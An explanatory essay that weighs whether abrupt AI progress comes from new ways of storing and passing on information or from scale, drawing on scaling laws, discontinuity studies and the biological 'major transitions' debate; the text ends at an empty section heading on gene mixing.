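# Do jumps in AI capability come from new ways of passing on information, or from scale?

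## What is the claim, and what would count as a jump?

Forecasters disagree about whether artificial intelligence will keep improving steadily or make abrupt jumps, and about what could cause a jump. Many point to scale, meaning more computing power, more data and larger models. Others think jumps happen when AI systems gain a new way to store what they have learned and pass it on, for instance when models begin to keep lasting memories or to learn from one another. In their view, more computing power alone mostly continues the existing trend.

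The idea comes from biology, where John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued that evolution has gone through "major transitions" in how living things store and transmit information, from the first replicating molecules to language. *Disentangling the schema turn* (2025), a paper on data modelling, quotes the passage. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026), a physicist's essay, extends the series to AI and counts life, human language and the AI revolution as the three great transformations. The essay argues that earlier information technology improved storage, transmission and retrieval, and that AI is new because machines now share in interpreting information. This is a claim about processing rather than transmission, and it could be true even if transmission mattered very little.

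In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described writing an essay with a chatbot, one passage at a time. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can.) The model's first suggestions were bad and Patel rewrote them, but after about four paragraphs the suggestions became good. When the session ended, the model lost everything it had picked up. Patel expected "a huge discontinuity" in the value of models once they could keep such lessons and thousands of copies, working in different jobs, could pool them, though broken early versions would give some warning. Six months later, in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) ruled out runaway gains for the first company to get there, because rivals would copy each partial success and the thousandth agent in a given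 job would learn less that was new than the tenth.

### Weights, context and scale

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text (a token), and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers measure training computation in arithmetic operations. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training computation, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Training a model with 10 billion weights on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations.

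After training, a model's weights usually stay fixed, but it can still take in new information through its context, the text and other input it reads while it works on a task. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories, because the model loses whatever it learned from its context when the conversation ends. The harness, the software around a model, can partly make up for this. It supplies tools, instructions and stored skills, and it can save notes to a file and put them back into a later context. A model that works through a harness on a task of many steps is called an agent.

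Scale covers training computation, data and model size, and also the computation a model uses when it runs. Its effect on prediction error follows a fairly regular pattern, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes as

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here L is the error, L∞ is the floor that no amount of computation gets below, A is a constant, and α is the exponent that sets how fast the rest of the error shrinks. *Chinchilla*, a well-known study of language models, fitted one exponent for model size and another for data, which *Predict before you train* (2026) reports as 0.34 and 0.28. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) derives that, if developers split computation optimally between model size and data, the exponent for computation is the product of these two numbers divided by their sum. This gives a small exponent, about 0.15. Ten times the computation then removes some 30% of the error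 above the floor, and halving that error takes about ninety times the computation.

A curve like this shows no sign of jumps, which is one reason people look elsewhere for them. But it describes only prediction error under a given training method, not which abilities appear as the error falls. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local fit to data, with different slopes in different regimes, and *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a survey that found such fits hard to reproduce. A better training method can also change the constants. Lowering A has the same effect as multiplying computation by a fixed factor, while raising α gives a benefit that grows with scale.

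These questions matter most for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and for how fast that happens.

### What is a transmission mode?

A transmission mode is a way of storing information and passing it to others. Modes differ in five properties: medium, fidelity (the share of the information that survives each copy), capacity, cost, and recipients.

| | Genome | Printed book | Model weights | An agent's notes |
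|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | DNA | Ink on paper | Numbers in a computer file | Text in a computer file |
| Fidelity | Very high; in humans roughly one error per hundred million letters per generation | Nearly exact for the words, much lower for the skill they describe | Exact | Exact for the words, lower for the experience behind them |
| Capacity | About 3 billion letters in humans | Up to a few million characters | Billions of numbers or more | In use, whatever fits in the context |
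| Cost | Producing offspring | Cheap to print, slow to read | Enormous to train, almost nothing to copy | Little to write, some computation at every reading |
| Recipients | Offspring, apart from exceptions such as gene exchange among bacteria | Anyone who reads the language | Any machine that can run the model | Any model or person that can read them |

Fidelity is the hardest of these to judge, because a perfect copy of a record may still convey a skill poorly. Patel describes a coding agent that condenses a long session into a summary. The agent would later undo a hard-won improvement because the summary, though intact, didn't include the reason for it. Patel compares the method to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and handing written instructions to the next one. *Prosaic Continual Learning* is more hopeful, and argues that context plus good saved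 memory can substitute for changing the weights for most practical purposes.

Capacity raises a different difficulty because it is a property of a mode but also a quantity that can be increased. A context window ten times longer, for example, could be seen as a new mode or as more scale. A workable rule is to call a change a new mode if information reaches holders it could not reach before, or survives where it used to be lost. More traffic through an existing channel counts as scale, though some cases will remain arguable.

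Evidence that an advance owed little to scale is not yet evidence that it came from a new way of passing on information. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmark discoveries behind today's language models, including neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer design in 2017, training on human ratings in 2022 and chains of written reasoning in 2024. Training on human ratings does carry people's judgments into the weights, but the transformer is a better design for a learner and did not give models a new way to pass information to one another.

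### What counts as a jump?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, supplies the standard way to measure a jump. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that lifts some measure of progress well above the past trend. The size of the discontinuity is how many years the old trend would have needed to close the gap. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) gives an example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

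AI Impacts' first example was computer chess, where it estimated a jump of a little over five years in the ratings for 2007. Its later study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, corrected this to four years, in 2008. Both figures are below ten years, the size above which AI Impacts calls jumps rare.

How rare jumps are depends on how one counts them. The full investigation covered 38 trends, and 20 of them had at least one jump of more than ten years' progress. But the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to jump, and some of the histories ran for centuries. Clear jumps of more than a hundred years' progress occurred about once per thousand years of trend history. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, did not make a ten-year jump in the ImageNet contest's error rate, although there were only two earlier years of results to extrapolate from.

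Whether something counts as a jump can depend on the measure. The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 was clearly a new way of passing on information, and AI Impacts puts it 2,085 years ahead of trend in the speed of a short message between continents. Yet the group found no ten-year jump in the amount of information that cables could carry over a given distance, and the first cable was far too slow for a book.

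A jump in this sense is a one-off rise in level, after which progress may resume at its old pace. A lasting rise in the growth rate does not count as a jump. For example, after the printing press, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43, and that change outlasted any single leap in output. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many tests into one capabilities index, which shows a recent rise in the growth rate for AI. The first reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. If 6 points a year was the old pace, the new one is only 1.3 years ahead after its first year and takes seven and a half years to get ten years ahead, and no single model along the way has to look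 like a discontinuity.

Rate changes are also hard to confirm while they are happening. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three of four measures; the fourth, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, fitted a straight line. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports from Anthropic's documentation that when the company tested for another change in slope with its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026, the new slope was 1.86 to 4.28 times the old, depending on which earlier model marked the break. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, according to Globaia.

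Growth can also pass a threshold beyond which it sustains itself, because each improvement shortens the wait for the next. Suppose the first step takes twelve months and every later step takes three quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many steps then fit into 48 months, though real growth would hit some physical limit well before that many steps. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that progress still accelerates if an obstacle makes every step take 50% longer. In the example, the total rises to 72 months. The French safety centre CeSIA calls growth whose rate itself keeps rising "fast continuous takeoff", and such a takeoff could be overwhelming without any break in the curve. AI Impacts doubts that feedback alone will produce such a takeoff in AI, since feedback loops are common and very few run fast and far enough to dominate anything.

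### Three readings of the claim

On the strict reading, only new modes cause jumps. One clear jump from scale alone would refute this, as would one from a better algorithm that left transmission unchanged. A possible counterexample from another technology is the steamship *Great Eastern*, which was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size simply because its builders made it enormous, although the lead shrinks to 11 or 13 years if the earlier trend is drawn as a steepening curve. Defenders can reply that ships don't learn. They can also cite AI Impacts' argument that if extra hardware produced outsized gains, developers would already be using all they could get, so a jump from hardware needs some reason why the opportunity opened suddenly. But AI Impacts also argues, against the modes explanation, that easy copying does not by itself produce a jump, because a new program mostly replaces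 a slightly worse one that was just as easy to copy. Weights have always been easy to copy, so for Patel's pooled learning to make the difference, the new element has to be the flow of lessons from the copies back into a shared pool.

A milder version of the claim, the rate reading, is that modes of passing on information determine how fast progress happens, while scale determines how far it goes. Book production after the invention of printing fits this reading well. It would count against the reading if a new mode spread widely without changing the rate of progress, if there were a lasting change in that rate without a new mode, or if progress stalled under a new mode while computation and data were still growing.

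On the scale-first reading, new ways of passing on information help only once there is enough scale. A similar idea appears in the debate over why other animals lack advanced culture. In a comment on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a participant asks whether other species lack the rudiments of culture because evolution happened not to produce them, or because those rudiments are of little use to an animal that is not already near human level in other ways. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives 40% to the explanation from usefulness, 45% to a lack of direct selection for cultural skills, and 15% to such skills being too complex for other species to acquire, and describes these numbers as very rough. The idea is easier to test in AI, by giving small and large models the same shared memory. If the small models gain as much as the large ones, that would be evidence against the scale-first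 reading.

Modes and scale tend to change together, which is a practical problem for all three readings. The 2008 jump in chess ratings is an example. The Swedish association that produced the ratings moved some programs to a much faster computer just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists kept the same hardware and also recorded huge jumps, so the program clearly mattered. The hardware mattered too, because the average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, roughly the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded the others. AI Impacts could separate the two causes only because the other lists had not changed their hardware.

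The effects of scale and of new ways of passing on information are harder to separate in reasoning models, which came out of a new kind of training, use their own context as a scratchpad, and do far more computation for each answer. The date of the change is also uncertain. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the start of Epoch AI's faster trend in early 2024, months before the first reasoning model came out.

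A clean test needs four systems: the old mode and the new mode, each at small and large scale. Even then, it may not be possible to divide the credit between mode and scale. Suppose the small system with the old mode scores 10, more scale alone raises that to 12, the new mode alone raises it to 13, and both together raise it to 40. The new mode seems to contribute 28 of the 30 points gained if scale is added first, but scale seems to contribute 27 if the new mode is added first. Both calculations are correct, so in such a case the claim "new modes rather than scale" is neither true nor false. We can still measure how much each adds when the other is already in place.

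## Were life's major transitions changes in how information is passed on?

The biological argument behind the claim dates from 1995, when Maynard Smith and Szathmáry published a book, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, and a short summary in *Nature*, *The major evolutionary transitions*. In the summary, they explained that evolutionary theory gives no reason to expect life to become more complex. Yet animals and plants are more complex than single cells, and some single cells are far more complex than others. They proposed the major transitions as a possible explanation for this increase in complexity.

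The original list has eight transitions. Jablonka and Lamb (2006) went through it in *The evolution of information in the major transitions* and asked what had changed each time. The table below draws on their paper. RNA is a close chemical relative of DNA. Prokaryotes are bacteria and other simple cells. Eukaryotes are cells with a nucleus, including those of all animals, plants and fungi.

| Transition | What changed in storage or transmission | Did independent units join into a larger one? |
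|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules to molecules in compartments | Molecules pass to the next generation as a group | Yes |
| Independent genes to chromosomes | Linked genes replicate together | Yes |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme to DNA genes and protein enzymes | DNA becomes the store, and a code translates it into protein | No |
| Prokaryotes to eukaryotes | Several chromosomes sit in a nucleus, and each daughter cell receives a full set | Yes |
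| Asexual clones to sexual populations | Offspring mix genes from two parents, so genes can move between lineages | In part: populations and species, which are not individuals |
| Single cells to multicellular organisms | Specialised cells pass on their state when they divide | Yes |
| Solitary animals to colonies with non-reproductive castes | Group members can inherit learned behaviour as well as genes | Yes |
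| Primate societies to human societies with language | Speech carries symbolic information | No |

### The genetic code, cell memory and language

Before the third transition, RNA probably both stored genetic information and acted as an enzyme, a molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, points out that these functions conflict. RNA built from more kinds of letter would make a better enzyme, but it would also be harder to copy accurately. Proteins avoid this conflict because cells build each one from a stored sequence instead of copying it, so proteins can take on a much wider range of functions.

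How this arrangement arose is uncertain. In Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's proposal, short chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, first attached to RNA enzymes and made them more effective. Other RNA molecules then helped to assemble longer chains, until the chains could work as enzymes on their own. These helper RNAs became the machinery that translates genes today, matching each group of three letters to one amino acid. This scenario doesn't explain when or why DNA replaced RNA as the store of genetic information. Jablonka and Lamb therefore count two transitions, first to DNA, which is more stable, and then to the code, though they note that the opposite order is more commonly assumed. Only the move to DNA gave offspring a new kind of hereditary material, since the code changed what cells could do with the material they inherited.

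Gene exchange between neighbouring cells may have helped to complete the genetic code. Szathmáry imagines two bacterial lineages whose codes only partly overlap. If genes from both end up in one cell, its proteins, including those that carry out translation, begin to contain amino acids from both codes. From then on, the cell cannot lose either part of the larger code.

Multicellularity depends on a different kind of inheritance. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same DNA, but when a liver cell divides it produces liver cells. This is partly because chemical marks on the DNA and on the proteins around it affect which genes are active, and cells restore these marks after they divide. Biologists call this epigenetic inheritance, or cell memory. Single-celled organisms have it too, so Jablonka and Lamb infer that early multicellular organisms took over an existing mechanism and made it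 more reliable.

Cell memory also helps to stop body cells from competing with eggs and sperm. A specialised cell carries the wrong marks for starting a new organism, and erasing them is difficult, as the many failures in cloning mammals show. Jablonka and Lamb describe a model by Lachmann and Sella in which cell memory could even start the division between body cells and reproductive cells. A simple organism has cell types A and B, and either can grow into a whole new organism. A heritable change then improves A. The improved A can still produce B, but B cannot produce it. B cells may then give up their resources to the improved A cells, which do all the reproducing from then on.

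But the first advantage of multicellularity may have been size. In Szathmáry's account, clumps of cells benefited because larger bodies can spread or feed better, and specialisation came later. That order resembles the scale-first reading, in which a new way of passing on information helps only once growth has created a use for it.

Jablonka and Lamb suggest that early humans at first had to learn every element of language from one another. In their account, as communication became more important to the group, natural selection favoured people who learned those elements quickly and accurately, and part of the ability became genetic. Szathmáry stresses how many types an inheritance system can transmit. A system is "limited" if it can transmit only a few, and "unlimited" if the number of possible types far exceeds the number of individuals that will ever live. A repertoire of twenty calls is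 limited, while DNA sequences and sentences with grammar are unlimited.

In *Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information*, Robin, Denton and colleagues (2021) see a less sharp break between human language and animal communication. Chimpanzees that meet a realistic model snake, for example, direct their warnings at group members who don't know about it. Robin and colleagues accept spoken language as a major transition, but they attribute humanity's transformation of whole ecosystems to a later step, storing symbols outside the body in writing.

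### Inheritance outside DNA

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry discussed every transition except language mainly as a change in DNA and the genetic system. Jablonka and Lamb argue that other forms of inheritance played a key role in all eight transitions. Their least familiar example is the inheritance of cell membranes. Cell membrane can form only alongside existing membrane of the same kind, so a cell inherits its membranes as physical structures as well as the genes for their components. The biologist Thomas Cavalier-Smith identified 18 such hereditary membranes. When bacteria began living inside another cell and became parts of the first eukaryotes, they probably had to preserve their own membranes in this way.

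Jablonka and Lamb make a similar case for chromosomes and social groups. The proteins and marks attached to DNA let a daughter cell resume its parent's pattern of gene activity soon after division. Birds and mammals learn much of their social behaviour from others, and traditions can persist in a group for generations. Jablonka and Lamb also add the origin of the nervous system to the list of transitions. They admit that they had overlooked it because its signals travel within one body. The nervous system greatly sped up communication between cells, and later allowed animals to learn by watching each other.

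The evidence is strong for multicellular bodies, but Jablonka and Lamb concede that very little is known about how inherited marks shaped early chromosomes. They also define information broadly, as any input whose form a living receiver can respond to in a functional way, so almost any reorganisation of living things will involve some change in information. And if cells already inherited membranes and patterns of gene activity before a transition, that inheritance alone cannot explain why the transition happened when it did.

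They score ten cases, counting the third transition as two and adding the nervous system. They find a new type of storage in nine and a change in transmission between generations in seven, but a clearly additional type of hereditary information in only three (DNA, social learning and language), with the first compartments as a possible fourth. The claim that life's major transitions were changes in information is therefore nearly true of storage, but much less true if it means that a new kind of inheritance appeared each time.

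### New information or new individuals?

The most common criticism of the 1995 list is that its entries don't belong together. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) explains that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry mentioned a second common feature besides information. After a transition, units that could once reproduce independently can reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. A mitochondrion, the structure that supplies most of a eukaryotic cell's usable energy, descends from a free-living bacterium and can no longer live outside the cell. Language doesn't fit this pattern, because people still have their own children rather than depending on a society to reproduce for them.

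Szathmáry's 2015 revision reduced the list to seven transitions: the first cells (now including chromosomes), the genetic code, eukaryotic cells, plastids, multicellularity, animal societies with non-reproductive castes, and human societies with language. Plastids, the structures where plants and algae carry out photosynthesis, were a new entry. Like mitochondria, they began as bacteria inside another cell. Sex was no longer listed separately but included in the origin of eukaryotes. Szathmáry argued that a mating pair does not become a component of a larger organism, and that its offspring are individuals, not new pairs. Robin and colleagues keep sex on the list because it allows the descendants of one individual to draw on genes from a whole population.

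Szathmáry kept both information and individuality, and described the combination as a strength of the theory. Information is meant to explain how organisms acquire new ways of inheriting, and individuality is meant to explain how cooperation creates larger units. But his table is weaker on information in some rows than in others. For plastids, it lists a genome made of compartments that work together, which it also lists for the eukaryotic cell, so plastids reuse an existing arrangement rather than add a new kind of inheritance.

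Many biologists have since dropped information from the definition. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* defines a transition as independent individuals forming a cooperative group that becomes an individual at a higher level. Its standard examples are the eukaryotic cell, multicellularity and insect-like societies with castes. This narrower definition makes it harder to use biology to support a theory about information, because it leaves out language, probably the clearest example of a new way to pass information on. The genetic code is also a doubtful case, although Szathmáry argues that it qualifies because parts of separate codes merged and could no longer replicate apart. Whether human society qualifies is still disputed too. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, by Carmel, Shavit and colleagues including Szathmáry (2023), introduces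 a set of papers on whether it is, or could become, a higher-level individual.

Robin and colleagues distinguish the joining of independent units, which they call a "Fusion", from a new form of storing or transmitting information, which they call an "Information Leap". The acquisition of mitochondria was a Fusion, while the switch from RNA to DNA was an Information Leap. They sort information into five levels: encoded in genomes, epigenetic, learned, inscribed outside the body, and generated by computer algorithms. In their view, ant and termite colonies fit neither category. A young queen who leaves to found a new colony takes her genes but none of the old colony's scent trails, and the workers resemble an organ whose cells move about separately.

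DNA and language are just as important under a narrower definition of "major transition", but the theory then needs evidence about particular Information Leaps and can't rely on the whole list for support. Robin and colleagues also warn that a new level of information may bring little benefit at first. The earliest animals able to learn can hardly have known more than their ancestors, and learning probably took a long time to become a serious advantage.

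### Energy as a rival explanation

Szathmáry describes the gap between prokaryotes and eukaryotes as the biggest known discontinuity in evolution. The information account also faces its strongest rival explanation here. In *The energetics of genome complexity*, Lane and Martin (2010) argue that bacteria never became complex because they lacked the energy. Copying DNA takes only about 2% of a growing microbe's energy, but making proteins takes about 75%, so a bacterium with ten times as many genes would need close to ten times the energy. Lane and Martin argue that mitochondria removed this barrier.

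They base their argument on averages. In their data, a bacterium runs on 0.49 picowatts (trillionths of a watt) and has about 5,000 genes. A protozoan, a single-celled eukaryote, runs on 2,286 picowatts and has about 20,000 genes. The protozoan has nearly 5,000 times as much power per cell and about 1,200 times as much per gene. If the bacterium had 20,000 genes and no extra power, the protozoan would have about 4,600 times as much power per gene.

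Lane and Martin then imagine enlarging the bacterium to the size of the protozoan. Bacteria generate their energy at the outer membrane, and a cell with 50 times the radius has one-fiftieth as much surface per unit of volume. Their claim of a roughly 200,000-fold advantage comes from multiplying 4,600 by 50, which gives 230,000.

A bacterium with 50 times the radius has 2,500 times the surface, so its total power would rise to about 1,200 picowatts, more than half that of the protozoan. The enormous difference per gene appears only if we also assume that the giant bacterium needs a full copy of its genome for every bacterium-sized part of its volume.

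The energy advantage that Lane and Martin describe depends partly on where cells keep their genetic information, so their explanation is less separate from the information account than it first appears. They argue that some genes for energy production must sit close to the membranes where it takes place. The giant bacterium *Epulopiscium* carries as many as 600,000 copies of its whole genome, spaced along its outer membrane. Mitochondria need far less DNA, with genomes that average about 30,000 letters in protozoa. The 200,000 mitochondria of a large amoeba therefore hold about 6 billion letters in total, but would hold 1.2 trillion if each had a full bacterial genome of 6 million letters.

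Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov reject the idea of an energy jump. They measure a cell's energy use in molecules of ATP, which supplies energy for the cell's work. Course slides from Arizona State University (2022) report their 2015 finding that building one cubic micrometre of cell, about the volume of a common gut bacterium, takes around 27 billion ATP molecules, and that this number rises almost in proportion to volume. A cell a thousand times larger would need roughly 27 trillion. In *Response to Martin and colleagues*, Lynch and Marinov (2018) report that this kind of scaling continues unbroken from bacteria to eukaryotes. They accept that acquiring mitochondria was a major turning point, but find no sudden gain in energy capacity.

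They also object to measuring power per gene. They say that dividing a cell's energy by its number of genes is like judging a car's fuel economy by dividing the size of its tank by the number of its parts. Lynch and Marinov, in *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, describe another explanation for large genomes. Extra DNA is slightly harmful, but in a small population natural selection is too weak to remove it, so it accumulates. This explanation involves neither more energy nor a better way of passing on information. Lane and Martin reply that prokaryotes with small populations show no tendency to evolve into eukaryotes.

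Both sides have problems with their data. Lane and Martin's averages come from 55 samples of bacteria and only 12 of eukaryotes, and they caution that even a hundredfold difference between individual measurements may not mean much. Gerlitz and colleagues, from Martin's group, checked 80 of the 246 values behind a later Lynch and Marinov paper. They reported in *Elusive data underlying debate at the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* that more than half of the 80 differed from the cited literature or did not appear there. Lynch and Marinov replied that the missing citations were in other tables of the paper, and that a corrected analysis gave the same conclusions.

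A weaker version of the energy argument, that mitochondria were needed for genomes to grow later, survives these objections better. Some eukaryotes have lost their mitochondria and have barely more genes than the largest prokaryotes, about 10,000. *Breath-giving cooperation* infers that a cell can swallow other cells without mitochondrial power, but still considers that power very likely indispensable for the later growth of genomes. Szathmáry makes the same distinction. The size of the benefit is less clear, because actual gene numbers rose far less than the theoretical limit. According to Lane's later paper, *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, eukaryotes have on average about 500 times more DNA than prokaryotes but only four times as many genes.

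Extra energy may not have been enough even for cells to expand their genomes. Szathmáry argues that they also needed a nucleus. Eukaryotic genes contain stretches that the cell must cut out of the RNA copy before making a protein, and the cutting is slow. The nucleus keeps the copy away from the protein-making machinery until the cutting is finished.

### How sudden were the transitions?

Most of the transitions with usable dates took a very long time to have large effects. Eukaryotic cells first appear in the fossil record about 1.6 to 1.8 billion years ago, but Robin and colleagues point out that they remained a minor part of bacterial ecosystems for roughly another billion years. Large, complex organisms began to transform the oceans only from about 635 million years ago. By then eukaryotes had evolved sex and complex bodies, and oxygen was rising towards its present level. More recently,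 ants originated 140 to 168 million years ago, according to genetic evidence, but became ecologically important only in the Eocene, which began about 56 million years ago.

One reason for such delays is that a change in inheritance can spread for reasons unrelated to its later importance. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* gives chromosomes as an example. Linking genes may have been beneficial at first because it reduced competition between them inside the cell. It only later allowed the complicated networks of genes that larger organisms need. DNA may have a similar history. Robin and colleagues describe a hypothesis that viruses were the first to use DNA, because early cells had defences that destroyed foreign RNA.

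The origin of a new form could still have been quick, even if its effects were slow. *The Biological Big Bang model for the major transitions in evolution* proposes that transitions with an "explosive" burst of new forms mark a change from one kind of evolutionary process to another. Biologists know of no early branch of eukaryotes that had only one or two of the group's main features (mitochondria, a nucleus and paired chromosomes). This supports a rapid origin, but there would be the same gap if such branches had existed and gone extinct. The fossil record is too thin to settle the matter. AI Impacts measures discontinuities in technology by years of earlier progress, but there is no agreed measure of biological complexity from which to make the same calculation.

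Another problem is that people choose the transitions after seeing what they led to. *Early evolution without a tree of life* compares the 1995 list with two others. Lane's ten great inventions include photosynthesis, movement, sight and warm blood. The biologist Eugene Koonin's six transitions include viruses and the main groups of bacteria. Only the origin of eukaryotes appears on all three lists. If people chose events partly because those events changed how information is passed on, then finding such a change in every entry proves very little.

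This kind of selection can leave out advances such as photosynthesis. Bacteria that used sunlight to split water added oxygen to the atmosphere and changed the planet's chemistry. Robin and colleagues note that the usual definitions exclude photosynthesis because it created neither a new individual nor a new form of information. It would count against the strict reading of the claim, that large advances require new ways of passing on information, unless we rule out advances in energy from the start.

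The opposite error is to overlook similar changes that led to little. Szathmáry lists these in a column called "limited transitions". One is an amoeba called *Paulinella*, which acquired its own photosynthetic bacteria independently of the ancestors of plants. Mills and colleagues date this to between 90 and 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, whereas the older acquisition of plastids led to more than 500,000 species of land plants. The amoeba's lineage is much younger and may yet diversify, but a change that produced so few species would not have been included in a list of life's greatest steps.

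Mills and colleagues raise the same issue in their criticism of the "hard steps" model. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than that, we should have appeared earlier. Carter concluded that it normally takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, because it depends on one or more extremely unlikely steps. Later writers' most popular candidates for these steps are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, animals and humans, which are on average 840 million years apart. Some writers used the major transitions as their list. Mills and colleagues call this a category error, since the transitions were never meant to be the milestones on the way to human intelligence.

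An event that seems to have happened only once may not have been unlikely. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij studied animal groups that had independently evolved the same feature, such as a shell tooth that some marine snails use in hunting. Between half and three quarters of the groups with a fossil record had five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily vanish without trace. Alternatively, the first lineage to succeed may have occupied the available niches and kept later ones out.

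Mills and colleagues propose that the delays occurred mainly because the environment had to change before each new form of life could exist. They don't claim to have refuted Carter, but their account fits the history of eukaryotes, which had nuclei and mitochondria hundreds of millions of years before there was enough oxygen for large, active animals.

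## How can a better way of copying speed up progress?

In the history of life, new kinds of inheritance often arrived alongside other changes, such as bigger cells or more oxygen, so it is hard to tell how much the inheritance contributed on its own. In a mathematical model, we can improve the copying and hold everything else fixed. Biologists and anthropologists have built several such models, for genes and for skills. Depending on the model, better copying raises the limit on progress, speeds progress up, or determines whether any progress happens.

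### Losing less of what is known

In the simplest model, each generation keeps a fraction f of what the generation before it knew and adds an amount r of its own discoveries. If one generation knows K, the next one knows

f · K + r

Knowledge levels off when each generation loses as much as it discovers, which happens at K = r/(1 − f). In the table below, r is 1 unit.

| Fraction kept (f) | Fraction lost | Ceiling | Generations needed to get halfway to the ceiling |
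|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 units | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10 units | About 7 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 units | About 69 |

Increasing f by a tenth, from 0.9 to 0.99, raises the ceiling tenfold, because the ceiling depends on the fraction lost, which falls from 10% to 1%. This is why a small gain in fidelity can look like a jump when copying is already good.

Knowledge grows gradually even when copying improves suddenly. If a society has levelled off at 10 units and then improves f to 0.99, it has 10.9 units one generation later and takes 69 generations to reach 55, or about 1,700 years at 25 years per generation. An archaeologist looking at tens of thousands of years of stone tools might see a sudden change, even though the people who lived through it would have noticed very little.

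Scale affects r in this model. If discoveries are proportional to the number of people, doubling the population doubles the ceiling, and so does halving the loss. The population would have to grow tenfold to match the step from 0.9 to 0.99.

The model's least realistic assumption is that r stays the same however much people know, since discoveries usually build on earlier ones. Suppose each generation also works out new knowledge equal to a fraction g of what the previous one knew. The next generation then knows (f + g) · K + r, and whether knowledge levels off depends on whether f + g is below 1. With g at 0.05 and f at 0.94, it levels off at 100 units. If f rises to 0.96, there is no ceiling, and knowledge eventually grows by about 1% per generation for as long as the assumptions hold. Raising g to 0.07 with f still at 0.94 would have the same effect, so crossing the threshold depends on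 how much new knowledge people create as well as how faithfully they copy what is already known.

The model also leaves out the time that good copying takes. Nakata and Takezawa (2023) included it in *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*. Their simulated learners explored a network in which the best rewards lay furthest from the start. Each learner had a fixed number of rounds, and a teacher could use some of them to lead the learner along a known route. After one lesson on a five-step route, only 5.75% of learners reached the end on their next attempt. More time on teaching still helped when learners had too few rounds to find the distant rewards by themselves. When the task was easier, they did better with more time to explore.

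Exact copying can also be a weakness if conditions change. Truskanov and Prat argue in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world* that learners who copy by trial and error may preserve a behaviour more reliably than those who imitate it precisely.

### How long can a genome be?

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a self-copying molecule can be before errors destroy the information in it. Suppose a sequence has G letters, and copying gets each letter wrong with probability u. The chance that a copy contains no errors is (1 − u)^G, which is close to e^(−uG) when u is small (e is about 2.718). Let s be the selective advantage of the best sequence, meaning that it makes s copies for every one that an average competitor makes. Only s · e^(−uG) of those copies are perfect, and the sequence survives only if this number is greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives the longest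 genome that selection can maintain:

G_max ≈ ln(s)/u

We might assume that an early RNA molecule that copies itself without enzymes makes one error per hundred letters and has an advantage of 2, meaning it copies itself twice as fast as its competitors. The limit on its length is then 0.693/0.01, or about 69 letters. A sequence of 60 letters leaves about 1.1 perfect copies for each copy a competitor leaves, and in the long run it makes up roughly a tenth of the population. A sequence of 80 letters leaves only 0.9 and eventually disappears.

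Three letters specify one amino acid, so 69 letters could describe a protein of only 23 amino acids, probably much too short for an enzyme that copies RNA accurately. But without such an enzyme, the error rate stays high and genomes stay short. Biologists call this problem Eigen's paradox.

Mammals make about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. With the same advantage of 2, the limit is about 69 million letters, a million times higher, because the error rate is a million times lower. Stronger selection has much less effect because the limit depends only on the logarithm of s. Raising the early molecule's advantage from 2 to 10 would raise its limit only from 69 letters to 230.

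Eigen's limit is inversely proportional to the error rate, like the ceiling in the retention model. But a genome beyond the limit loses its best sequence altogether, whereas a society with poor retention still keeps some knowledge. The formula assumes only one sequence has the advantage, but in real genomes many letters can change without harm. This is one reason the human genome can be more than forty times longer than 69 million letters. Sexual reproduction also relaxes the limit.

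### What does mixing genes add?

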